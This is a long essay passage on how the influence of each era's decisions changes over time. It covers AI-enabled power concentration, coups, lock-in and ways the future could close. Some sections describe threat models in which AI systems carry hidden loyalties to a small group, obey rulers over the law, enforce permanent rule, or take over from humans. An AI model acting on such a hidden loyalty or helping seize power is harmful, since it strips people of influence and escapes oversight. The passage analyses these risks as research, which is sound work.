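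In practice, MacAskill and Ord were much closer than their priors suggest. After allowing for facts such as how early we live and how small civilisation still is, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, though he called the figures made-up and unstable. Ord's priors of 2.5% and 5% are 2.5 to 50 times as high.

One participant in the discussion proposed testing the priors against the past. MacAskill's reasoning would have made it extremely unlikely that people would reach the Moon within their first million years, or that farming would lead to the modern world within about 10,000. Another participant replied that Ord's kind of prior does badly too, because it would have led people to expect these things much sooner than they happened. The second participant also distinguished firsts from records. The first year with a Steve probably came early in history,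 but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time. A decisive event such as extinction is a first, but the time of greatest influence is a record, so the history of inventions may tell us little about when that time will come.

### The same argument applied to the trend

MacAskill's inductive argument requires that we are more influential than the people who came before us. That claim also makes us special, so self-sampling gives it a low prior too, as Mogensen points out. MacAskill's self-sampling argument therefore counts against a premise of his inductive argument. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000.

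The difficulty is smaller, but still real, for the whole generation. The 8 billion people alive now are about 8% of everyone who has ever lived. Going from 8% to 90% confidence that ours is the most influential generation yet requires a Bayes factor of about 100. MacAskill would have to get this "decisive" evidence from a few comparisons with past dates, while maintaining that the informal arguments for the hinge are worth little more than a single trial.

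He could reply that if influence has always risen, every generation was the most influential up to its time, so ours is not special. This is a good answer if the rise has been long and steady. But if influence was flat for most of history and jumped recently, our position is unusual. His comparisons fit a recent jump about as well as a steady rise.

If influence kept rising until the end of history, the first 100 billion people would be the least influential of all. With a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being one of the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion, the same as if influence always fell and they were the most influential. Someone who rejects the hinge claim only because it puts us at an extreme should therefore also reject an endless rise. MacAskill avoids this problem by expecting influence to peak within the next few thousand years, but that peak would still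 be extraordinarily early in a future with so many people.

MacAskill's warning about bias is harder to use against the claim that importance is rising, because people are more likely to overstate the importance of their own time than to understate it. How much the warning should count against the hinge claim depends on how well people can judge such questions.

### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill now trusts some of that reasoning more than he used to. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called his earlier approach the "outside view" and detailed reasoning about particular changes the "inside view", though he dislikes both terms. Taking the outside view, he had expected progress to continue at the past century's stable rate.

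The coronavirus shows how the outside and inside views can lead to different predictions. Someone who relied on long experience of ordinary life in January 2020 would have expected an ordinary spring. But if 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every five days, more than 400,000 will have it after 60 days. Both approaches extrapolate a trend, but someone taking the inside view picks out the trend that will soon disrupt the others. MacAskill credits people who reasoned this way with predicting when a vaccine would arrive, in addition to their successes with solar power and AI. Some invested based on their views and earned far more than the market.

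He also believes the evidence about AI itself has improved greatly since 2017, when he says he wrote his original argument, which he published in 2019. Researchers have since documented rapid growth in computing power and in the efficiency of AI methods, and AI systems do fairly well on tests of machine learning research. He acknowledges that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his current views.

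MacAskill compared the two approaches only informally, and said, "I wish I had done it more formally". He did not say he had chosen the questions or forecasters in advance, so he may have remembered successes more easily than failures. The forecasts also concerned events that happened within a few years. Being right about solar power is some evidence of good judgement about technology, but nobody has a record of correctly judging which century matters most.

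Even so, better evidence that inside-view reasoning works could matter a great deal, depending on the prior. Suppose such reasoning always identifies the hinge of history when people are living at it, and a good track record convinces us that the reasoning gives a false alarm at 1% of other times instead of 10%. The Bayes factor then rises from 10 to 100. For someone whose prior is one in 100 million, the probability of living at the hinge rises only from one in ten million to one in a million. For someone whose prior is 1%, the top of MacAskill's 2019 range, it rises from about 9% to about 50%.

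## How AI could put power in a few hands

If a small group took lasting control of the world, later people would have less to decide, however capable their civilisation became. Power consolidation, in which a small group gains control of a state or the world, has always faced the obstacle that nobody can govern alone, but AI might remove it.

### Why rulers need other people

A dictator can't collect taxes, guard prisons and run power stations alone. The people who do this work can refuse, work slowly, leave the country or rebel. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep states roughly in line with what their citizens want. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers. A government has a reason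 to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to grant political rights if it needs a motivated army. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

Oil-rich countries show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its income from sources like oil a rentier state. Its rulers can do without most taxes and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter a great deal whether a country has free institutions before it gets this kind of income.

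The need for cooperation is also a weak protection, because a ruler needs only enough helpers, not everyone's consent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 and had no shortage of people to help them.

AI could weaken even this protection, one job at a time. Developers build a system that can do a job that only people could do before, such as assessing taxes or guarding a border. The government adopts it because it is cheaper, or because rival states already have one. The people who used to do the job can no longer stop it from being done by refusing, so the ruler needs fewer people to agree.

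Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officers to carry it out, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI systems do the work of 90 officers and always obey, only the other ten could refuse, and the chance that all of them obey is about 60%. In practice, officers' decisions depend on what their colleagues do, and one refusal seldom stops a coup, but the danger still grows as the number of people who must cooperate falls.

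Automation concentrates power in this way only if the AI obeys whoever is in charge. Developers could instead train it to follow the law, and a system that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger check than 100 officers who might or might not refuse them. AI's effect on power therefore depends heavily on whose instructions it follows and who can change them.

### A seizure of power from inside

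In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, such as the leaders of a government or an AI company, could use AI to seize control of a state. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A group whose AI systems could do the work of an army and a civil service would need to persuade far fewer people.

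For a seizure of this kind, AI systems must already do much of the work of the armed forces or the government, and they must obey the group instead of the law. According to 80,000 Hours, a state might openly train its military AI to be loyal to the head of government, or someone might give AI systems a loyalty that their users don't know about. The group must also keep everyone else from finding out in time to stop it, which is easier if it has much better AI than they do. With a large enough advantage in AI, the group might not need the state's forces at all.

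Political leaders and AI company executives would have different advantages in gaining power. A president legally commands the armed forces but may not understand the AI systems they use, while the executives who build those systems understand them better but have no right to command soldiers. Measures that protect against one group can help the other. For example, officials who closely supervise AI companies are better placed to misuse the companies' systems.

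The main reason to doubt that this will happen is that nearly everyone who is powerful now would lose power. Legislators, judges, generals and rival companies already have influence, and they can demand safeguards before they hand over anything important. Armies also have reason not to rely on weapons they cannot check. Anyone plotting to seize power with AI would also have to trust it, because an AI with goals of its own might take power from them next.

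These are good reasons to expect most attempts to fail. But the safeguards have to be in place before the automation, and a government that fears losing a war may not wait for them. Hidden loyalties might also survive careful testing. And the people who could object lose their positions gradually, so no single step has to look like a coup.

### One country or company outgrowing the rest

No government today makes all the important decisions, so seizing a single state would not give anyone control of the world. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers how one country could come to dominate the others without attacking them.

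When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. As in Karnofsky's argument, a country could then turn extra output into more workers, so growth would keep getting faster. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. He illustrates the idea with the equation

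Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leading country starts with 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year, while all the others together start with 40% and grow by 4%.

| Years from the start | Leader's share of world output | Time until the leader's output next doubles |
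|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8 years |
| 10 | 69% | 3 years |
| 16 | 93% | 4 months |
| 16.6 | 99% | 12 days |

The leader gains little for a decade, then nearly everything in the last few years. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so physical limits must slow the leader down at some point. The others are safe only if they do so early enough. Davidson thinks AI and machinery could plausibly both double within weeks with the best possible technology.

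The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold, because that would exceed 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

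The leading country must also be able to cut back its trade. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, so a sudden break would be very expensive. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. He thinks a government might accept even that if its economy would soon double at least once a year, and might avoid most of the loss by reducing trade gradually.

Davidson worries most about another objection, that countries behind the leader can copy its inventions. Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. The leader's own companies would help spread its technology, since most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. An American company might earn the most by having its AI show German workers how to build new kinds of robots in German factories. Germany would then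 have robots that could build more robots.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, which would make it poorer in the short run. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from an alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or from a small group that has already seized power at home. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the technologies that put industrial countries far ahead of others, and describes what the government is doing to keep America in the lead. A government can pursue that aim while selling AI to the whole world, so the aim is not evidence of a plan to hold other countries back.

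A single company would find it much harder. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and doubles them every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. Davidson first expected each doubling to take about a year, but later came to see monthly doubling as more plausible than he had thought. The government would also have to let the company acquire enough industry to build an army.

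### A gradual loss of influence

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has been stable for over a century. If AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose business to those that don't. People would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. People without jobs also couldn't put pressure on employers by striking.

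Governments would face similar pressures. Suppose taxes on wages supply $60 of every $100 a government raises. A policy that cuts everyone's wages by a tenth costs it $6. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only $5 of every $100, the same policy costs it 50 cents. The government would then lose much less revenue by neglecting its citizens' education or health. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what they mean. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

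For AI to put power in a few hands, it has to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, because workers who remain essential keep their bargaining power. Competition has to be strong enough that companies and states fall behind if they hold back from replacing people. Voters also have to lose their leverage before they have secured an income and a say in decisions.

A few owners or officials might direct the AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which nobody directs them and most economic activity serves purposes that no human chose. Most people would lose their influence in both cases, but only the first is power consolidation as defined here.

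Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline treat society as passive, with each change making the next more likely and nobody resisting. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks highly skilled workers may be better able to organise than those who lost their jobs to earlier machines. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly. People may even rebel in anticipation of advanced AI.

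This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, but we can infer less from it about where the struggle would end. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need workers, so resistance has the best chance while people are still hard to replace. Unrest could also give a frightened government a reason to automate its police.

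Votes might protect people for longer than their work does. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies try hard to please them. So political rights do not depend on each person's usefulness to the state. But these countries still depend on other citizens' work, and nobody knows whether elections would still constrain governments if hardly anyone worked.

### Concentration among AI developers today

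Economic power is still spread more widely than it would be in any of these scenarios. No country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1%.

The best AI model also changes often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that 17 other models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some of these leads ended when a new model scored higher by less than the margin of error.

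The leading company changes less often than the leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. All the leading models have come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Competition between companies protects against one of them seizing power, but much less against a government that could take control of all three.

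Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The difference from its earlier estimate, three months and 7 points, is too small to show that the gap is widening. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, a similar index by the company Artificial Analysis may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

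When open models lag by only a short time, it is harder for one company to keep a monopoly on knowledge, but someone with a free copy of a model still needs computers to run it. A government with a million times as many chips as a citizens' group can run a million times as many copies. Companies also use some unreleased models internally, which no public index covers. If progress became ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would be 80 points instead of 8.

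The cost of computing favours concentration more clearly. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 calculations. That is about fifty times its estimate for V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released nine months later. Few organisations can afford to train models at Grok 4's scale. But V4 Pro scored slightly higher, at 149.7 against 147.1, so matching an older model can cost far less than building it did. High costs limit how many organisations can compete for the lead, but the winners wouldn't necessarily be able to defy a court or an army.

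AI is also starting to replace the people who develop it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure. If the figure is right, the company may soon need fewer researchers, who are among the people best placed to notice and expose an abuse of its systems. But the figure does not measure how many people can still stop a project, since AI could lead most of a company's research whether thousands of employees check the results or only a dozen.

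## Whether concentrated power could become permanent, and what that would do to the trend

A small group that took control of the world might not keep it, since no ruler or ruling group has held power for more than a small fraction of human history. Whether AI would change this depends on why past rulers lost power.

### What has ended earlier regimes

A ruler's death doesn't necessarily end concentrated power, because regimes often survive it. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on a study by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime lasted through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a dictator left in some other way. Part of the difference comes from how long these dictators had ruled. According to Good Authority, they had been in power for an average of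 16 years, compared with seven for those who left by other means, so they had more time to build a system that could outlast them. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor expects most of the systems run by today's ageing autocrats to survive their deaths.

Over many successions, though, the risk of failure adds up. If each ruler lasts 16 years and the regime has an 87% chance of surviving each death, it has about a 25% chance of surviving ten deaths and a one in 1,000 chance of surviving fifty, which would take 800 years. A regime can also survive while its goals change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

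Ending death would not be enough to make power permanent. Finnveden and his co-authors also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators fall before they grow old. Svolik (2012) argues that they have to control the population and share power with an elite. Of the dictators in his data who served between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those.

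Foreign rivals ended other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire had existed for about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Rivals can also change a society without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

New technology can shift values as well as military power, as printing did when it helped Protestantism spread. Finally, rulers have never been able to see or control most of what happens in their societies, as Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

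### Keeping goals fixed

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, could keep a government's goals fixed indefinitely. Suppose one country dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives it control of the army and police, and stores copies of it in many places. If a dispute arises, or if later versions have learned so much that their goals might have changed, officials can restart the original and consult it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

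Copying would allow the goals to last so long. Suppose each copy of a stored rule has a one in 1,000 chance of being damaged in a given year, and that machines compare the copies once a year and correct them to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about three in a million, so the rule would probably not survive a million years. With eleven copies, the chance of losing the rule within a billion years is about one in two million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they must be far enough apart that no single earthquake or asteroid could destroy most of them.

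However, perfectly stored goals would not guarantee stable behaviour. An AGI that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns could shift its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting AI systems often, and using systems that have learned little to supervise those that have learned a lot. For hard cases, officials could describe the situation in different ways to many fresh copies of the original AGI and compare their answers. If an argument kept changing the copies' judgments, rulers could keep it away from all of them. In the extreme, they could halt philosophy or even technological progress. The three researchers consider the case for lasting storage solid, but are less sure that goals would stay stable, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

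Rulers might also specify their goals badly, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Rulers without competitors would have an easier version of this problem, since human-level AI would be enough and they could use slow, expensive checks. But suppose they tell the AGI to preserve democracy, and it counts any country with elections as democratic, even if only one candidate may stand. The rulers would lose what they meant to protect, and nobody else would gain the power to fix it. Such errors make it harder to predict what would become permanent, but they make permanence less likely only if they happen to leave people a way out.

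### Enforcement without human helpers

Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, rulers no longer have to worry about them refusing orders. But rulers still have to prevent revolts by everyone else. The most expensive way would be to have an AI watch each person at all times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022, renting computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of at least six per decade. If it kept falling at that rate, the cost would drop below $20 trillion a year after two decades and to about half a trillion after four.

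Rulers could probably manage with much less surveillance. They would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

MacAskill thinks rulers might not need surveillance. He expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose designers can choose what they value, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's values too. A population designed to approve of its rulers would not rebel. The same technology could freeze moral views even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it could end that progress by accident.

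Cybersecurity may be a weak point in any such system. If a single government ran everything on similar software, a hack that might have disabled one of many independent governments could disable it everywhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this their main uncertainty about how much control rulers would need.

### Quarrels and changes of mind

Rulers could avoid succession if technology stopped ageing or copied their minds into computers. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. This might solve the problem of disloyal insiders, but each copy might want power for itself and turn on the others. AI systems with no interests of their own would be safer subordinates for a ruler.

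A ruling group of 1,000 people would have even more to quarrel about, but their quarrels would not necessarily help anyone else. If half the group overthrew the other half, 500 people would rule instead of 1,000. Outsiders gain the most when rival rulers need their support, but rulers with AI armies might not need it. The rulers could also build an AI to enforce an agreement among themselves, so they would no longer have to trust one another.

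A dictator might voluntarily give up power after thinking carefully about what would be best. MacAskill thinks such reflection is less likely under a dictatorship, because dictators never have to hear opposing arguments. He also expects the people most likely to become global dictators to be unusually prone to traits such as sadism and psychopathy.

Over a long enough period, even a dictator reluctant to give up power might change their mind, unless they first made that impossible. MacAskill thinks people may one day be able to alter their own beliefs and desires precisely, so that a religious zealot, for instance, could choose to have unshakeable faith. Suppose a ruler has a 2% chance in each century of giving up power and a 3% chance of making their rule irreversible. One of these will eventually happen, and the chance that the rule becomes irreversible first is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. Karnofsky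 also points out that an open society can always become closed later, but may then never reopen.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how much the range of likely long-run outcomes has narrowed, rather than by whether anyone still has the power to change them. They do so because a ruler who could change course but never will narrows that range as much as one who can't.

### Rivals, decay and the settlement of space

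Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Governments could still attack one another even if their leaders never aged and their citizens never rebelled. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, similarly objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might compete and evolve indefinitely, like life on Earth.

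But rivalry could end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before everyone else might gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The great powers could also sign a treaty dividing the galaxy between them and use AI to enforce it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anyone else's territory.

MacAskill considers this last outcome plausible for star systems. He estimates that the sun probably produces enough energy within minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. If each system then belonged indefinitely to whoever reached it first, the balance of power when the ships left could last as long as civilisation, even without a world government.

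On Earth, however, no defence has stayed ahead for long. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. For an advantage to last, people would have to stop inventing new weapons while defenders were ahead. MacAskill expects this could happen eventually, once people have made nearly every major discovery. Before then, a new weapon or ideology could upset the balance between rivals. A single dominant power would be safer, because it could ban research that threatened it and would start with a large advantage over anyone who ignored the ban.

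Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values or control of the world. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person but often change their values, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he suggests that a world government might decay as empires, old firms and legal systems have. Large programs decay as programmers add features, because the parts come to depend on one another so heavily that further changes are too difficult. Programmers then replace the whole program, which would be much harder with a world government.

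These examples are good evidence that long-lived organisations usually change, but weaker evidence about one that is determined to stay the same and can restart its original advisers. Software becomes harder to use largely because people keep changing it and the systems around it. But a government that tried to freeze everything might cope badly with anything unexpected. Even if it decayed, people might not become free, because an inflexible government without rivals could last a long time, and its collapse might destroy civilisation. Hanson also worries about a world government that does not decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent government with bad values.

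He adds that any power ruling the Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this exception. But a billion-year regime would still last thousands of times as long as our species has existed.

Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can hold power for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power at each stage, its chance of surviving 30 stages, which would span more than 10 billion years, would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

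No past regime has come close to improving its security that quickly, so the history of failed regimes is a reason for doubt, though a weaker one if AI removes the main causes of those failures. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that, leaving aliens aside, a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They add that this is only a claim about what is feasible, and that people might not choose to do it.

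### Why permanent rule is an exception

Later generations normally have more to decide because they can do more, such as cure diseases, change the climate or settle other planets. Under permanent rule, civilisation would keep gaining abilities, but most people would have no say in how it used them.

In the earlier invented example, 500 million people in period A can shift 1% of the future's value, and 8 billion people in period B can shift 10%. If 1,000 rulers in period B control half of that 10%, each ruler can shift 0.005% of the future's value, and each other person can shift about 6 parts in a trillion. Each ruler then has as much influence as 8 million other people. Period B as a whole is still ten times as important as period A, but an ordinary person in B has less than a third of the influence of a person in A.

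Now suppose that a later period C has 20 billion people, who together could shift 20% of the future's value if the future were still open. By then, the 1,000 rulers control all but 0.01% of the future's value. They may still be able to change course, or they may have made their rule irreversible.

| | Whole period | Each ruler | Each other person, in parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | No rulers | 20 |
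| B, power shared equally | 10% | No rulers | 12.5 |
| B, 1,000 people control half | 10% | 0.005% | 6 |
| C, rulers can change course | 20% | 0.02% | 0.005 |
| C, rule is irreversible | 0.01% | Almost nothing | 0.005 |

If the rulers can still change course, period C is the most important of the three, but nearly all of its importance comes from the decisions of 1,000 people. If their rule is irreversible, even they have almost nothing left to decide. Concentrated power is enough to make most people's decisions matter less, but the importance of a whole era collapses only if that power also becomes permanent. A dictatorship that falls after a century might cause only a brief dip in the trend.

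### Other ways the future could close

Permanent human rule is not the only way that later decisions could lose their importance.

| What closes the future | Capability afterwards | Who can still change the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Ends, unless another civilisation replaces ours | Only members of that civilisation |
| Takeover by AI systems | Can keep growing | The AI systems, unless their goals are fixed |
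| Permanent human rule | Can keep growing | The rulers, until their rule is irreversible |
| Uncontrolled competition | Can keep growing | Nobody, because competition decides |
| Voluntary agreement on values | Can keep growing | Perhaps everyone, but they no longer want to |

Extinction would end human decisions, but this is consistent with a trend that depends on growing capability, because human capability would end too. Extinction may also leave more of the future open than one would expect. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, the chance that nobody replaced us would be 25%. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than if nobody could replace us,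 provided that the replacements were as good as we are on average.

A takeover by AI systems is much more like permanent human rule, because capability could keep growing after people lost control. If the AI systems still disagreed and changed their minds, their decisions could remain important even though human decisions did not. MacAskill points out that anyone who thinks such a takeover would be bad for the distant future is already comparing one kind of civilisation with another. He sees no strong reason why they could not also compare futures ruled by different groups of humans.

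The future could also take a course that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmers could feed more people on the same land, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. Competition between digital minds could similarly favour those that worked hardest or copied themselves fastest, whatever people wanted.

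Assadi argues that a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this. He finds it difficult to see what else would. If each had a 50% chance of failing to appear, given that the others had also failed, the chance of having none would be 12.5%. Assadi doesn't give an estimate, but argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three before they dismiss such a future.

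The same three conditions could help make someone's rule permanent. MacAskill has suggested limiting competition so that people could spend centuries working out which values are best. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this might lock in its own values. Protecting the world from uncontrolled competition could therefore increase the risk of permanent rule.

People might also settle the future by agreement. Suppose that after centuries of free debate nearly everyone accepted the same values and built institutions to protect them. Later decisions could matter as little as they would under a tyrant, but this would be because people had already answered the big questions well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that people could design institutions to resist every kind of change except the kinds they endorse, such as change through votes or moral argument.

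Power consolidation is therefore one of several ways that capability could grow while later decisions mattered less. It deserves separate attention because it can greatly reduce most people's influence before it becomes permanent, while others may still be able to reverse it. People have also often tried to achieve it. Many rulers have wanted to stay in power for as long as they could, whereas almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct.

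### An exception to the trend, or its end

Lock-in can also be described as the end of a rising trend. People gain more and more power over the future until someone has enough to settle it, at which point importance peaks. The two descriptions differ over whether growing capability tends to bring about lock-in, though they can agree completely about when importance rises and falls.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a reason to think lock-in will happen eventually. If a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each century, it will almost certainly enter one if it lasts long enough. With a 1% chance per century, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of avoiding one for 100,000 years. If that is our situation, the rise in importance was always going to end, and it would be odd to call lock-in an exception to the trend.

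But the chance of lock-in might fall towards zero if people found lasting ways to prevent it. Karnofsky uses the term "true dynamism" for a future that remains free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately protect diversity. The importance of each era's decisions could then keep rising with capability. A permanent dictatorship would be an exception to that trend, because growing capability would not have made it inevitable.

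Even if the future stayed open in this way, the decision to protect that openness might be the most important one ever made. If the protections lasted for billions of years, they would themselves be a form of lock-in. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people may have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else open.

Describing lock-in as the end of the trend is more accurate if lock-in is hard to avoid. But the rising-trend claim would still fail, because importance would stop growing while capabilities expanded. A weaker claim is that importance rises until some event prevents later decisions from changing the future. This is easier to defend but less useful to a donor, who could no longer assume that people a few centuries from now will have more influence. It also leaves out how influence is distributed. In the invented example, most people's importance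 fell between periods A and B, well before the overall peak.

### Why a small chance of lock-in matters

Lock-in does not have to be likely to make earlier decisions more important. Suppose a reform makes the world 10% better, but half of the remaining effect disappears every 200 years. Over all time, its benefits add up to as much value as the present world produces in about 29 years. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone soon locks the reform in for a million years. The expected benefit of that possibility is

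0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 years

of the present world's value, or about 35 times as much. Almost all of the reform's expected importance would then come from something that probably won't happen.

Lock-in could also make much older decisions more important than they now appear. MacAskill thinks the American founders might have shaped the very distant future. This could happen if the United States won the race to develop superintelligence and then used AGI to enforce institutions based on the Constitution's liberal ideals. The delegates of 1787 could not have foreseen this, so their time would be more pivotal but not more influential in MacAskill's sense.

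MacAskill expects the variance of the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. For example, if the future were certain to be either perfect or worthless, with equal probability, a shift in the odds to about 79 to 21 would reduce the variance by a third. That would still leave a great deal for later people to influence. The estimate is his own judgement, and it does not directly measure importance, because events that nobody could have changed would also reduce the variance.

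The danger of permanent rule makes today's decisions more important only if people can reduce it. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century that a small group takes permanent control and halves the value of the future. Safeguards that reduced the chance to 4% would gain 0.5% of the future's value. But if the same danger returned in every later century, preventing it once would mostly delay it, as with extinction. The safeguards would be worth much more if people used the delay to build lasting protections.

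People may have to act to prevent permanent rule before it is technically possible. If a government can use ten years of secure power to gain another twenty, the last good opportunity to stop it may come while its leaders can still die, its soldiers can still refuse orders, and its AI systems are still too unreliable to govern alone.

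## Observations that would tell the views apart

Four views are still defensible: the importance of each era's decisions keeps rising, has been falling since early in history, peaks around now, or follows no steady trend. People who hold these views agree about much of what has already happened, so to make progress they need to look for events about which their predictions differ.

| What to observe | Keeps rising | Has been falling | Peaks around now | No steady trend |
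|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the largest decisions | Grows from era to era | Was greatest early on, and later people work within those choices | Is global now and shrinks later | Grows and shrinks repeatedly |
| Persistence, comparing decisions at the same age | New decisions last at least as long as old ones did | Older decisions lasted longer | A few decisions become almost permanent | Has little to do with the date |
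| Reversibility, when people make a serious effort | Efforts keep succeeding | Efforts to undo old choices fail more and more often | Efforts succeed today but start to fail for the largest choices | Depends on the kind of decision |
| Foresight | Improves | Improves too slowly to make up for lost options | Is already good enough to act on the main dangers | Improves for some subjects and not for others |
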